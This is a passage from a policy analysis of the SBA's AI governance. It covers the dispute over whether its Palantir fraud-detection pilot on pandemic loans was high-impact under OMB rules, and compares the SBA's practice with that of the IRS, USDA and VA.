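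The two projects are probably the same one. The SBA described both as pilots, both looked for fraud in pandemic loans, and officials mentioned only one fraud pilot to GAO. But the SBA may have been testing a separate model of its own. In that case, it had two fraud tools to classify, and the arguments below would apply to each.

### Why the SBA is searching old loans

Smith reports that the inspector general has estimated that at least $200 billion of lending under the two programs was fraudulent. In the July release, Loeffler put suspected fraud at "as much as 20%" of more than $1.2 trillion in aid, which would be about $240 billion.

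An estimate of the total does not identify the borrowers who committed the fraud, and the government has recovered much less than it thinks it lost. From fiscal year 2020 through 2025, the inspector general's work with the SBA, the Secret Service and others helped recover more than $30 billion in improper payments from the two programs, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about 15 percent of the $200 billion estimate, which overstates the share of fraud recovered because improper payments also include honest errors.

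The SBA has begun referring suspected fraud to agencies that can collect money. It referred more than 560,000 borrowers, tied to $22 billion in loans, to the Treasury Department, and called this the largest referral package in its history. *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities* (Russell, 2026), a local newspaper's copy of a joint announcement by the SBA and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports that the SBA also referred more than $200 billion in suspected fraud to the IRS. The headline puts the loan fraud behind the tax investigation at "potentially" $100 billion. All of these figures describe suspected fraud, and they should not be added together because they may count many of the same loans.

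Better data analysis is a sensible response to this problem. GAO's *SBA Priority Recommendations* had urged the SBA to analyze data across its programs to find applicants trying to defraud more than one of them, and to check what applicants said against outside data. Software that links applications might find complex schemes that the SBA's 2021 tool could miss, such as fraud by a group whose loans each look ordinary on their own.

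The pilot was also cheap. The first 150,000 suspended borrowers had an average of about $67,000 in suspected fraud each, so recovering that amount from five borrowers would more than cover the $300,000 contract. The SBA therefore did not need much success to justify a trial, though these figures don't show whether the software worked, since suspending a borrower does not recover any money.

Finding some of the fraud may not require new software. FedScoop's *SBA enters 'new phase' with Palantir on anti-fraud efforts* notes that many of the cases Trump officials have publicized came to light under President Biden. Some of the losses were also avoidable. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that the SBA had not fully followed its inspector general's recommendations when it made the loans, and that this contributed to billions of dollars in fraudulent payments.

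### What suspension means for borrowers

By July 2026 the SBA had announced suspensions in five states. Each average in the table is the suspected fraud divided by the number of borrowers.

| State | Announced | Borrowers | Suspected fraud | Average per borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | January 1 | 6,900 | $400 million | $58,000 |
| California | February 6 | 112,000 | $8.6 billion | $77,000 |
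| Maine | By June 4 | 1,500 | $93 million | $62,000 |
| Ohio | June 4 | 27,000 | $1.1 billion | $41,000 |
| Wisconsin | July 8 | 7,800 | $375 million | $48,000 |

The total then rose almost sixfold in about two months. In mid-September, Vice President JD Vance announced that the SBA had suspended nearly 870,000 borrowers tied to an estimated $39 billion, according to *US suspends 870,000 borrowers over suspected fraud* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs barred* (2026) gives the same number. The average is about $45,000 a borrower.

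No public evidence shows that Palantir's software found these people. The SBA announced the Minnesota suspensions on January 1, according to the Star Tribune's *What we know about claims of SBA fraud in Minnesota*, four days before it signed the contract. Hughes reported at the time, in *Small Business Administration bans thousands of Minnesota borrowers over suspected pandemic-era fraud*, that the agency did not say what had prompted the Minnesota review.

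The other suspensions came after the pilot began, so the software could have contributed to them. But the July release lists them as part of the SBA's wider campaign and does not credit the software. Loeffler described what the software "will" do, which suggests its main contribution was still to come.

The consequences are serious with or without AI, because the ban on new loans includes disaster loans, as SBA (2026) said in its February announcement about California. If the SBA wrongly suspended a sole proprietor, that person might not find out until they applied for a loan to rebuild after a hurricane.

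A suspended borrower may also face a Justice Department lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. The department reported more than 200 pandemic-related settlements and judgments under the act in fiscal year 2025, worth over $230 million, according to Goodwin's *SBA Analytics Initiative May Accelerate Pandemic-Era Relief Fraud Enforcement* (2026). Goodwin, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, has a reason to stress the danger.

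Goodwin's examples show why software could struggle to distinguish fraud from error. The Paycheck Protection Program's rules went through several versions. An applicant might have to count its affiliates' employees, calculate payroll costs correctly and certify that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary. SoftBank Robotics America paid more than $3.5 million to resolve allegations that it was too large to qualify once its affiliates were included. A model could detect a mismatch between an application and a company's corporate records, but it could not easily determine whether the owner lied, misread the rule or relied on an earlier version of it.

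The SBA has said much less about mistakes than about suspensions. The July release does not explain how to contest a suspension or say how many borrowers the agency has cleared. Suspension notices typically ask for specific documents by a deadline, which gives borrowers some chance to respond. FedScoop's coverage of the contract, the expansion and the advisory mentions no lawsuit by a suspended borrower and no confirmed case of the software flagging an honest borrower.

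### The inspector general's case

Bracken quotes the inspector general's advisory as saying, "OIG believes this falls under OMB's definition of a high-impact use." The advisory adds that SBA managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent."

The text of M-25-21 supports the inspector general. The category of presumed high-impact uses that covers loans also includes "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services", so it would be hard to argue that a search for fraud in government-backed loans falls outside it.

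OMB also applies the presumption to the "use or expected use" of AI. The SBA therefore can't avoid the presumption just by saying the model was still in testing. If the agency expected to suspend people because of the model's flags, the presumption could apply before it suspended anyone.

A second presumed category may apply. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it identifies criminal suspects or produces risk assessments about individuals "in law enforcement contexts." That wording does not limit the category to police agencies, so it could cover the SBA, which is not one. The SBA says that the software will support criminal enforcement and that it is working with the Justice Department. If the agency sends prosecutors a list of people whom the model has ranked by suspicion, that looks a lot like identifying suspects.

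The effects are also large enough, since suspension removes access to SBA loans altogether.

### The managers' case

Bracken does not report why the managers thought the pilot was not high-impact. The best argument for their view is that a flag is only a lead and not a principal basis for a decision.

Suppose the software flags a restaurant's loan. An investigator then gets the restaurant's payroll tax filings, finds that it had no employees in 2020 and recommends suspension. The tax filings justify that decision, and the investigator would have reached the same conclusion after a tip from a neighbor. This account fits the SBA's description of the tools as a way to "surface data and leads."

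The managers may also have been describing a test that affected no one. An agency could run a model on old loans, compare its flags with cases investigators had already resolved, and then discard the flags. The advisory's wording, that the model "would be potentially flagging" loans, is at least consistent with a tool that had not yet affected any borrowers.

They might even argue that some of the software is not AI. A search for every pair of loans with the same tax number, for example, follows a rule that a person wrote. The SBA could suspend thousands of borrowers based on such a search without using AI as OMB defines it, even if it ran the search on Palantir's software. This argument cannot apply to the whole project, because the SBA advertises its use of AI, but it could apply to many of the suspensions.

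The managers' case is weaker on procedure. Bracken reports only what managers told the inspector general's staff, and does not mention the written notice or public summary that OMB requires to rebut the presumption. An agency with no process for identifying high-impact AI also has little basis for saying it has already determined that one use is not high-impact.

### What would settle the disagreement?

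Whether the pilot was high-impact under M-25-21 depends on what officials do after the software flags a loan, so the two sides could agree on what the memo means and still disagree about the pilot. The SBA could help resolve this by publishing how long staff spend on each flagged loan, what records they read and how often they reject a flag.

The number of suspensions gives some reason to doubt that people examine every case closely. If the September total includes the earlier suspensions, the SBA added about 720,000 borrowers in two months. Spending ten minutes on each would take 120,000 hours, which would require roughly 340 people reviewing loans full-time for those two months.

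This does not prove that officials relied on AI. The SBA may have reviewed many of these borrowers earlier, since it had already sent more than 560,000 to the Treasury Department. It may also have used simple rules. But if the agency suspended people in bulk, it must have relied heavily on automated output or on lists from earlier reviews. If AI produced a list and officials suspended the people on it without looking at their records, the use was high-impact.

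The inspector general's view is more convincing, especially since July. A short experiment that produced only leads could have fallen outside the definition, but that is harder to argue for a tool the SBA is deploying to identify fraudulently obtained money "for further action". The SBA could still show that its investigators reach their own conclusions, but it should have to produce evidence.

The inspector general's opinion does not bind the agency. Hartley Caldwell, the SBA's Chief AI Officer, can overrule the managers at any time and classify the pilot as high-impact, but Caldwell also heads the technology office that was the customer for the Palantir contract.

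### How many honest borrowers could a good model flag?

Even an accurate model can produce many false alarms when most borrowers are honest. The following numbers are invented and do not describe Palantir's software or the SBA's loans.

Suppose a model searches 1,000,000 loans, of which 5 percent, or 50,000, are fraudulent. It flags 80 percent of the fraudulent loans, or 40,000, and misses the other 10,000. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 950,000 honest loans, or 19,000. Of the 59,000 flagged loans, 32 percent are honest.

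The model wrongly flags only 2 percent of honest loans, yet almost a third of the borrowers it flags are honest. An agency that advertised only the first figure would make a flag seem much more reliable than it is.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. The table uses the same model throughout and varies only the share of fraudulent loans.

| Share of loans that are fraudulent | Fraudulent loans flagged | Honest loans flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
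|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 71% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 19,000 | 32% |
| 20% | 160,000 | 16,000 | 9% |

The last row uses the same percentage as Loeffler's estimate, but that estimate is a share of the money, not the number of loans. If fraudulent loans were larger than average, they would make up a smaller share of the loans than of the money. The SBA could improve the results by running the model only on loans that already looked suspicious for other reasons, since fraud would be more common among them.

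The SBA could also make the model more cautious about flagging loans. Suppose a more cautious setting flags only 0.5 percent of honest loans but catches 60 percent of fraudulent ones. With fraud at 5 percent, the model would flag 4,750 honest loans instead of 19,000, but it would miss 20,000 fraudulent loans instead of 10,000. Someone at the SBA, not the software, has to decide how many honest borrowers it is acceptable to suspect for each additional fraudster caught.

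Careful review can prevent most of the harm. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 59,000 flags would take staff nearly 20,000 hours, or a year's work for nine or ten people. If they recognized 90 percent of the honest borrowers as honest, 1,900 would remain under suspicion, compared with 17,100 if they tended to trust the software and recognized only 10 percent.

The same arithmetic can help show whether a flag is a principal basis for decisions. In the first example, good reviewers would reject about a third of the flags. If reviewers reject almost none, either the model is far more accurate than the one in the example or the reviewers are accepting whatever it flags. A blind review of a random sample of flagged and unflagged loans would show which.

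Goodwin reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department invited private data miners who bring fraud cases to explain "why and how their data signals reliably correlate to fraud". The SBA could reasonably ask Palantir for the same explanation and publish a summary of the answer.

### Could the pilot exemption apply?

An agency can skip the minimum practices for a high-impact pilot that meets OMB's four conditions, so the SBA might not have had to follow those practices even if the inspector general was right to classify its pilot as high-impact.

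The original contract fits the first condition well, because a 90-day, $300,000 trial is limited by ordinary standards. However, a cheap contract can still cover millions of loans, and the number the pilot searched is not in the public record.

The second condition is a certification from the Chief AI Officer, and Bracken reports none. The SBA may never have considered one, because managers who believed the pilot was not high-impact would have seen no need for an exemption.

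The third condition, letting people opt in and out, makes little sense for a fraud search because people who committed fraud would opt out. OMB requires it only "when possible" and only for people who "may interact with" the AI, so not offering the option would probably not have disqualified the pilot.

Finally, the SBA had to apply the minimum practices where practicable, and it could have applied some of them without warning suspects. It could have tested the model on loans whose outcomes it already knew, including proven frauds and loans whose borrowers investigators had cleared. It could also have trained staff to question the flags and made sure that a person heard any appeal.

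The exemption is less important than it first appears because all but the last day or two of the pilot's planned term fell before April 3, 2026, the deadline for the minimum practices. The stronger criticism is of what the SBA did afterward.

The July expansion would be very hard to fit within the exemption. OMB exempts pilots for a "proposed" use of AI, but the SBA said it was "deploying" the software and had moved to a new phase. Exempt pilots must also be limited in scale and duration. The SBA announced no end date, and the work covers two programs that together provided more than $1 trillion, so calling it a pilot again would not meet that requirement.

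If the software was high-impact, the SBA had to have the minimum practices in place by July, unless Caldwell had granted a waiver. An impact assessment from the pilot might not have been enough, because OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in a tool's scope or purpose. Without the practices, the SBA would have to stop using the AI, though it could keep investigating fraud by other means.

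The inspector general's six recommendations, as Bracken describes them, don't include doing any of this for the fraud pilot. The SBA agreed to create a process for identifying high-impact uses, but that agreement doesn't require it to change its position on the pilot.

### Did the pilot belong in the 2025 inventory?

OMB told agencies to submit their inventories by December 22, 2025, and its instructions do not set December 31, or any other date, as a separate cutoff for which uses to include. The SBA could argue that the inventory covered 2025 and that it signed the contract in January 2026, but it could not point to such a cutoff for support.

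An agency also has to report AI before using it. OMB's "pre-deployment" category includes uses in the "acquisition stage", so a tool the SBA was trying to buy in December belonged in the inventory even though no one had signed a contract.

The contract record suggests that the purchase had begun by December 22. The "26" in the solicitation number indicates fiscal year 2026, which started on October 1, 2025, so the government asked for bids between then and January 5. If it asked after December 22, it had at most two weeks, including Christmas and New Year's Day, to receive a bid and sign. That is possible for a small order with one bidder, but an earlier start seems more likely.

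Even if the purchase began too late for the submission to OMB, the SBA had time to add it to the public version of its inventory. The agency published that version on March 12, about three-quarters of the way through the planned 90-day pilot.

GAO gives no start date for the fraud pilot. Officials listed it for GAO separately from the projects that had begun in 2025, which is consistent with a start in January 2026 but does not confirm it.

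The SBA might also have had a legal reason to leave the pilot out, because some details of how investigators find fraud are sensitive. But OMB wants agencies to withhold only the sensitive details when they can publish the rest. The pilot was already publicly known, since the contract had been public since January and the SBA announced the expansion in a July press release.

The SBA may have broken no rule by leaving the pilot out of its inventory in March if the purchase began after December 22 and the use was not high-impact. OMB only encourages most updates between the yearly rounds, but it told agencies that they "must" update their inventories, as appropriate, to reflect compliance with the April 3 deadline for high-impact AI. If the inspector general is right about the classification, the SBA therefore had more than encouragement to add the pilot. An entry would also have required the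 SBA to state on OMB's form whether the use was high-impact, and the public could have seen the answer months before the inspector general questioned it.

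## How does the SBA compare with other federal agencies?

Most of the 24 CFO Act agencies have published an AI strategy, but the SBA still had not finished its own in September 2026. Several of the agencies that have published one do not take the later step of carrying out the required safeguards for particular AI tools.

### What the 2025 inventories show

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and labeled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It includes pilots, planned uses and retired uses, which make up roughly 9 percent of the total, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

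Federal agencies' reported AI uses rose 69 percent over 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Government Executive reports a 105 percent increase, but it started from an early 2024 count of 1,757 uses. The 69 percent figure is better because the fuller total for that year was 2,133, according to PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. It still probably exaggerates how fast agencies took up AI. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started reporting research and development projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the increase was about 51 percent.

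The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, almost half. High-impact uses made up 12.3 percent of the 2025 total. In 2024, when the labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", the share was 16.5 percent. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those with one of the 2024 labels, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

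Agencies also listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not. Counting these as high-impact would have made the high-impact total a quarter larger. SBA managers were therefore far from alone in deciding that a sensitive use, their fraud pilot, fell outside the definition. But the other agencies at least recorded their decisions in an inventory, where outsiders could see and question them.

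Formal permission to delay AI safeguards used to be common. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported that, in an early count of the 2024 inventory, agencies had obtained extensions of up to a year for 206 of 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses. The original deadline for the safeguards was December 1, 2024, and M-25-21 later set a new one of April 3, 2026.

Waivers are rare by comparison. None of the compliance plans that FedScoop found in fall 2025 confirmed that an agency had granted one. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that by April 2026, the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department had labeled as not high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed one.

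The small number of waivers does not mean that agencies were meeting the requirements. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have tested a tool but left the field blank, and the inventories came out before the April deadline. Still, the gap is so large that some of the safeguards themselves were probably missing.

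### How unusual are seven uses?

Brookings groups agencies by number of employees. In 2025, midsize agencies, which have 1,000 to 14,999 employees, reported an average of 48 AI uses, and small agencies reported an average of five. The SBA has a few thousand employees, so it is midsize, but its seven uses are much closer to the average for small agencies.

A low count is not a failure in itself. A few agencies with many AI uses can raise the average, and agencies differ in what they need AI for. The Social Security Administration, which is many times larger than the SBA, reported only about 33 uses. OMB also lets agencies report common commercial tools separately unless a use is high-impact, so widespread chatbot use might not add to an agency's main count.

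Like the SBA, the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported no high-impact AI uses. The Export-Import Bank is a closer comparison because it also guarantees loans. It said it had no high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, but its compliance plan described how it identifies such uses. The SBA reported zero without having a process for finding them, so its count is much less reliable.

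### Who has published a strategy and a compliance plan?

Soon after the September 30, 2025, deadline, FedScoop found about 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies, some of which were too small to need a strategy. It found neither document for nine of the CFO Act agencies.

Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists later documents with their dates. The table combines that list with the documents FedScoop described.

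| Documents found | CFO Act agencies |
|---|---|
| Both, dated by September 30, 2025 | Agriculture, Commerce, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Interior, Labor, State, Treasury |
| Both, with later dates | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency, Health and Human Services, National Science Foundation, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |
| Strategy only | Defense, Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
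| Compliance plan only | General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Social Security Administration |
| Neither | Agency for International Development, Education, Justice, NASA, SBA |

That makes at least 16 strategies and 17 compliance plans among the 24 agencies. There may be more, because a vendor's list can miss documents. The list has only one document for Justice, a strategy that appears to date from December 2020, and one for Education, guidance from July 2025.

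Seven agencies were late with a strategy, according to Carahsoft's dates. Energy missed the deadline by one day and Defense by just over three months. These dates are rough. Carahsoft dates the VA's documents to January 2026, although FedScoop was already quoting the VA's compliance plan in the fall. The government shutdown that began the day after the deadline probably explains some of the delays, but it cannot explain why the SBA's strategy was still unfinished almost a year later.

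Agencies had done somewhat better under the previous memo. About a month after the 2024 deadline, 86 percent of CFO Act agencies had published their compliance plans, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. The SBA was slow then too, telling FedScoop two days after the deadline that it would post its plan imminently.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count of generative AI policies. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their strategies and compliance plans, but it doesn't require them to publish the generative AI policy they must develop, so an agency could have one without making it public. The SBA is not the only CFO Act agency without one. In May 2026, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department had missed the December 2025 deadline for its policy.

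### The IRS: safeguards without records

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, audited the agency's AI risk management. Its report was dated September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, and came out on September 28, the same day as the SBA advisory.

TIGTA interviewed program managers and data scientists and reviewed how the IRS had documented its checks on the data behind its AI. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that TIGTA examined five AI uses. One had detailed documentation of its testing, and the other four had none. These cases show that the IRS had no consistent practice, though five are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency.

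IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to write down or standardize the procedures. That may be true, but without records, neither TIGTA nor a new IRS employee can tell whether a check was adequate or repeat it when the data change. The IRS agreed to adopt standard procedures and said it had already done so.

The finding on risk assessments is more serious. TIGTA told the IRS to follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI, and the IRS promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact uses it had already deployed "as of November 2026". Those assessments were due on April 3, so the IRS was running at least some high-impact tools months after it had to assess them or stop using them, unless it had a waiver or a pilot exemption, neither of which Bracken mentions. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, also reports that the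 IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases.

The IRS uses far more AI than the SBA. FedScoop reported that the IRS's public inventory for 2025 had 61 entries, up from 49 the year before. In a March 2026 report on the IRS's AI skills, information and management, GAO counted 126 active uses as of June 2025. The public inventory left out 65 of them because they were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects. Cohn's article refers to "hundreds of uses".

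A few years ago the IRS looked more like the SBA does now. TIGTA (2025) received several lists of AI projects from the IRS that did not match, and recommended that the agency speed up work on its new governance structure. The IRS agreed, and its manual now makes a senior official responsible for the inventory and for independent reviews of all high-impact uses. The 2026 audit shows that even with these responsibilities assigned, the IRS did not finish all its assessments on time.

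### Agriculture: a strategy, but no reviews of high-impact AI

The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which also makes and guarantees loans, received the closest thing to a point-by-point check against M-25-21. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covers all 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory and is based on inspection work from July 2025 through March 2026.

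USDA met four of the seven requirements the inspectors checked. It had a Chief AI Officer, a compliance plan, a published strategy and a yearly inventory. It had not updated its internal policies, written a generative AI policy or implemented the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The inspectors did not list the governance board among the requirements they tested.

The inspectors then picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked for the documents showing how USDA had classified them. The department had not performed or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors chose the eight for their apparent risk, the result is weak evidence about the other 74, but reviews mattered most for these eight.

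The security findings cover all 82 uses. Of these, 73 had gone into operation without an authorization to operate. Two of the nine with an authorization lacked required paperwork.

USDA's inventory also relied on the owners of AI tools to report them once a year, with no other way to check the list, a weakness the SBA should avoid. USDA has since promised a checklist for every IT purchase. Staff would have to confirm that any AI is in the inventory and that someone has determined its impact, and the Chief AI Officer or a delegate would then approve or reject the submission. A similar checklist at the SBA could have caught the fraud pilot, which the technology office bought under a contract, but it would not catch an employee using a free chatbot.

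### Veterans Affairs: the wrong tools got the safeguards

The VA has labeled more AI uses as high-impact than any other agency. Around the April 2026 deadline, it filled in the inventory's compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies. It also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

The VA's inspector general found that clinical staff were using two general chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, without proper oversight. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* describes the review, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The VA had stronger controls for a separate pilot that drafts clinical notes, including a way for staff to report problems and for the agency to spot patterns in them. It had no comparable controls for the chat tools, and it could not identify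 medical records written with AI to check them for errors later.

VA leaders had compared generative AI to a search engine. The VA's inspector general called the comparison flawed because these tools synthesize information rather than just find it. The inspector general told the VA to evaluate them as high-impact, and the VA agreed with the recommendations. The review identified risks to patients, but FedScoop's account mentions no confirmed injuries.

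This resembles the SBA's dispute over the fraud pilot, since in both cases managers considered a tool less consequential than the inspector general did. The VA already had a large system for handling high-impact AI, but it still did not catch the tools.

### Having the rules and applying them

The SBA's main problem is that it lacks the basic structures for governing AI. The IRS and the VA have these structures, and their main problem is failing to apply them to individual systems. USDA has some of both problems.

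The fraud pilot suggests that the SBA may have the second problem as well. If the inspector general is right that the pilot was high-impact, the SBA misclassified it. It is hard to say how often this happens at the SBA. TIGTA could ask the IRS for testing records on five high-impact uses and count how many existed, but nobody can run the same check on the SBA because it has not labeled any use high-impact.

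Other agencies' experience gives little reason to expect that a board and a strategy alone will make the SBA's AI safe. The Department of Transportation has a review committee that reports to its AI governance board, and a system for tracking high-impact uses and waivers. Yet it was among the agencies that had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions after the April deadline. It may have applied the safeguards without publishing the results. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring procedures and no completed independent review.

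Some agencies did act on their rules. By its own account, the Department of Labor, which has a standard impact assessment form, paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards. It had only one high-impact use left to manage. M-25-21 is supposed to make agencies stop noncompliant uses, but they first have to know which of their tools are high-impact.

These reviews cannot measure how much difference a board makes. Inspectors general look for problems, so agencies where governance works well may attract less attention. None of the reviews compares the errors of well-governed and poorly governed AI tools.

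The causes appear similar across agencies. USDA put adopting AI ahead of security and governance, according to its inspector general. The IRS did not prioritize documentation, and VA leaders put quick access to chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. SBA managers said they had concentrated on infrastructure. A board could change such priorities if its members are willing to delay a tool that a program office wants. If they only approve a charter and a strategy, the SBA could end up where the IRS was in September, with high-impact tools still awaiting the reviews its policy required.

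## What does the SBA's record suggest about whether it will follow through?

The SBA will probably finish the missing AI documents, though late, but its record gives less reason to expect staff to follow them. The agency has rarely had difficulty agreeing with the inspector general. On March 31, 2026, it had no overdue decisions about how to respond to older reports, but 129 recommendations from those reports were still open, according to SBA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The SBA's agreement to all six AI recommendations is therefore weak evidence that it will carry them out.

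### An earlier board that did not meet

The closest precedent is SBA OIG's *SBA’s IT Investment Governance Framework* (Report 24-10, March 2024), a management advisory on how the SBA oversees its technology spending. It found that the responsible board had not met as required, and that the SBA had not reported projects' performance against their targets or taken corrective action on those that fell short. The inspector general had reported significant problems with these controls over the previous six years. The agency had also identified them "without taking meaningful action to resolve" them.

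The board was the Business Technology Investment Council, one of the existing bodies that could have taken on the AI governance board's job. In October 2022, the inspector general had already found that the council had not met in over a year, MeriTalk reported. Both Trump and Biden appointees led the SBA during the six years before the advisory, so the problem did not begin with the agency's current leaders.

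The SBA agreed with five of the inspector general's six recommendations and partly agreed with the other. It promised to schedule consistent council meetings, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Pledges Range of IT Management Fixes by Aug 30*. Two years after the advisory, three of the six recommendations were still open. One is that the SBA make sure its Architecture Review Board checks new technology for compatibility with existing systems and the council approves new investments before the agency buys them. The SBA's target date for this was August 31, 2025.

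That recommendation was still open when the SBA signed its fraud-detection contract with Palantir in January 2026. It is not publicly known whether either body reviewed the purchase, and the $300,000 order may have been too small to need the council's approval. A review would have given the SBA another chance to notice that the tool belonged in the inventory.

### How often does the SBA finish what it agrees to?

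The SBA had 166 open recommendations at the end of 2024, according to SBA OIG's *Open Recommendations as of December 31, 2024* (2025). About 100 of them were still open 15 months later, so the agency had closed roughly 40 percent.

The results differ sharply between offices. The table follows the oldest recommendations on the list, from reports issued before October 2023.

| Responsible office | Open on December 31, 2024 | Still open on March 31, 2026 | Closed |
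|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Access (loan programs) | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Entrepreneurial Development | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Chief Information Officer | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Other offices | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The Office of the Chief Information Officer, which would do much of the work on AI governance, closed none of its nine recommendations. They come from two 2022 reports on information security, and the SBA's target dates for all nine fell between February and August 2025. One is for the agency to move eligible systems to the kind of continuous authorization that OMB now suggests for AI.

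These figures probably make the outlook for the AI recommendations seem worse than it is. Agencies close easy recommendations quickly, so a list of old ones consists mostly of hard ones. Many of the SBA's old recommendations require it to review thousands of loans or recover money, which is much more work than writing a generative AI policy. Nine recommendations from two reports are also too few to support a firm prediction.

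The SBA has been similarly slow to carry out the recommendations GAO considers most important. It carried out two of 13 in the year to May 2025, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). GAO also dropped one from the priority list and added seven, which left 17.

A fix can lapse after the inspector general closes a recommendation. After a 2019 audit, the SBA set up a process to verify damage before paying out disaster loans, and the inspector general closed the recommendations. The agency moved to a new lending platform in 2023 but did not carry over enough of the checks. When SBA OIG reviewed the files for 28 disaster loans approved in fiscal year 2025, 12 had no photographs of the claimed damage. Only one file contained a contractor's estimate, an insurance report or repair receipts. What happened to the SBA's 2024 inventory suggests that an AI inventory process could lapse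 in the same way if the agency built it around a particular system or employee.

### Why weak security matters for AI

In May 2026 the inspector general published the SBA's yearly security evaluation for fiscal year 2025. Outside auditors rated ten areas from 1 to 5, with 4 as the baseline for effective controls. The SBA fell below the baseline in nine of them, according to SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act Evaluation Report* (2026). Six areas received a 2, which means the agency had written policies but staff did not follow them consistently. Incident response received a 5.

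Three areas had worsened since the previous year: risk and asset management, identity and access management, and continuous monitoring. The inspector general made 17 new recommendations, and the SBA agreed to all of them. Another 13 recommendations from four earlier evaluations were still open.

AI depends heavily on the three areas that declined. Asset management includes keeping a list of the agency's hardware and software, which SBA staff had not done consistently. Without a reliable list, the technology office has no good way to check whether program offices have reported all their AI. The inspector general had recommended a fix a year earlier, and officials said they were still moving to a new tracking system.

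Access controls determine who can see or change the data an AI tool uses. For a search of pandemic loans, that data could include borrowers' tax and bank details. Continuous monitoring can catch problems that a supplier's update introduces later.

The auditors also found that officials could not show they were continuously monitoring risks from outside technology suppliers. SBA procedures required contractors to provide material for review but did not specify what evidence to supply or how staff should document the review. This is a concern for any AI tool the SBA buys, including Palantir's. But the evaluation does not show that Palantir's software is insecure, because the inspector general's office submitted the results in August 2025, months before the SBA signed the contract.

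The AI inventory is due annually, and the SBA has not always met another annual requirement. Officials had not fully approved the annual security assessments for two of the seven systems the auditors reviewed. One assessment lacked a required signature. Officials said the other system was on a three-year cycle, although SBA procedures call for an assessment every year. The inspector general recommended that the SBA define "annual" in its policies.

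### A promised tool that the SBA abandoned

The first of the 17 recommendations asked the SBA to finish setting up a new system for governance, risk and compliance. The SBA had already shut down the previous system without a replacement, and it later dropped the new one too. Bracken could not tell from the inspector general's November report why the agency dropped the new system.

Robertson wrote that the replacement from ServiceNow would be the central record of every system's security authorization, including expiration and renewal dates. It would alert the people responsible for each system to upcoming deadlines and show the status of authorizations on a dashboard for the agency's chief information security officer.

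The SBA agreed to a specific plan in the spring and had a different one by the fall. Switching products is not necessarily a failure, and ServiceNow may do the job better, but the change shows that a resolved recommendation is little guarantee that the agency will carry out the agreed plan. The SBA could likewise replace its plans for AI governance before the inspector general sees any results.

If the ServiceNow system works, the SBA could also use it to record which systems contain AI and who last reviewed them, alongside the security information. Robertson's letter, as Bracken quotes it, does not mention this.

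### What the inspector general had already said about AI

SBA OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Small Business Administration* (2025), published on December 18 for fiscal year 2026, included a section on AI. It warned that AI could affect decisions on loan guarantees and grants, expose private financial information and affect applicants' credit records. It also raised concerns about the cost of keeping AI tools up to date and secure.

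SBA managers told the inspector general that they had formed an AI working group and a board to oversee AI use. Nine months later, the inspector general found that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board, so the board the managers described may never have met.

The list also shows that the SBA's last posted generative AI policy expired in early 2025, shortly before OMB told agencies to develop such policies. The SBA may therefore have an old text to revise, which makes its lack of a policy in September 2026 harder to explain.

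As of November 2025, the SBA had reported no AI uses, even though it had AI pilots. It had assigned a new Chief AI Officer by August, but the inspector general said the agency needed more internal guidance.

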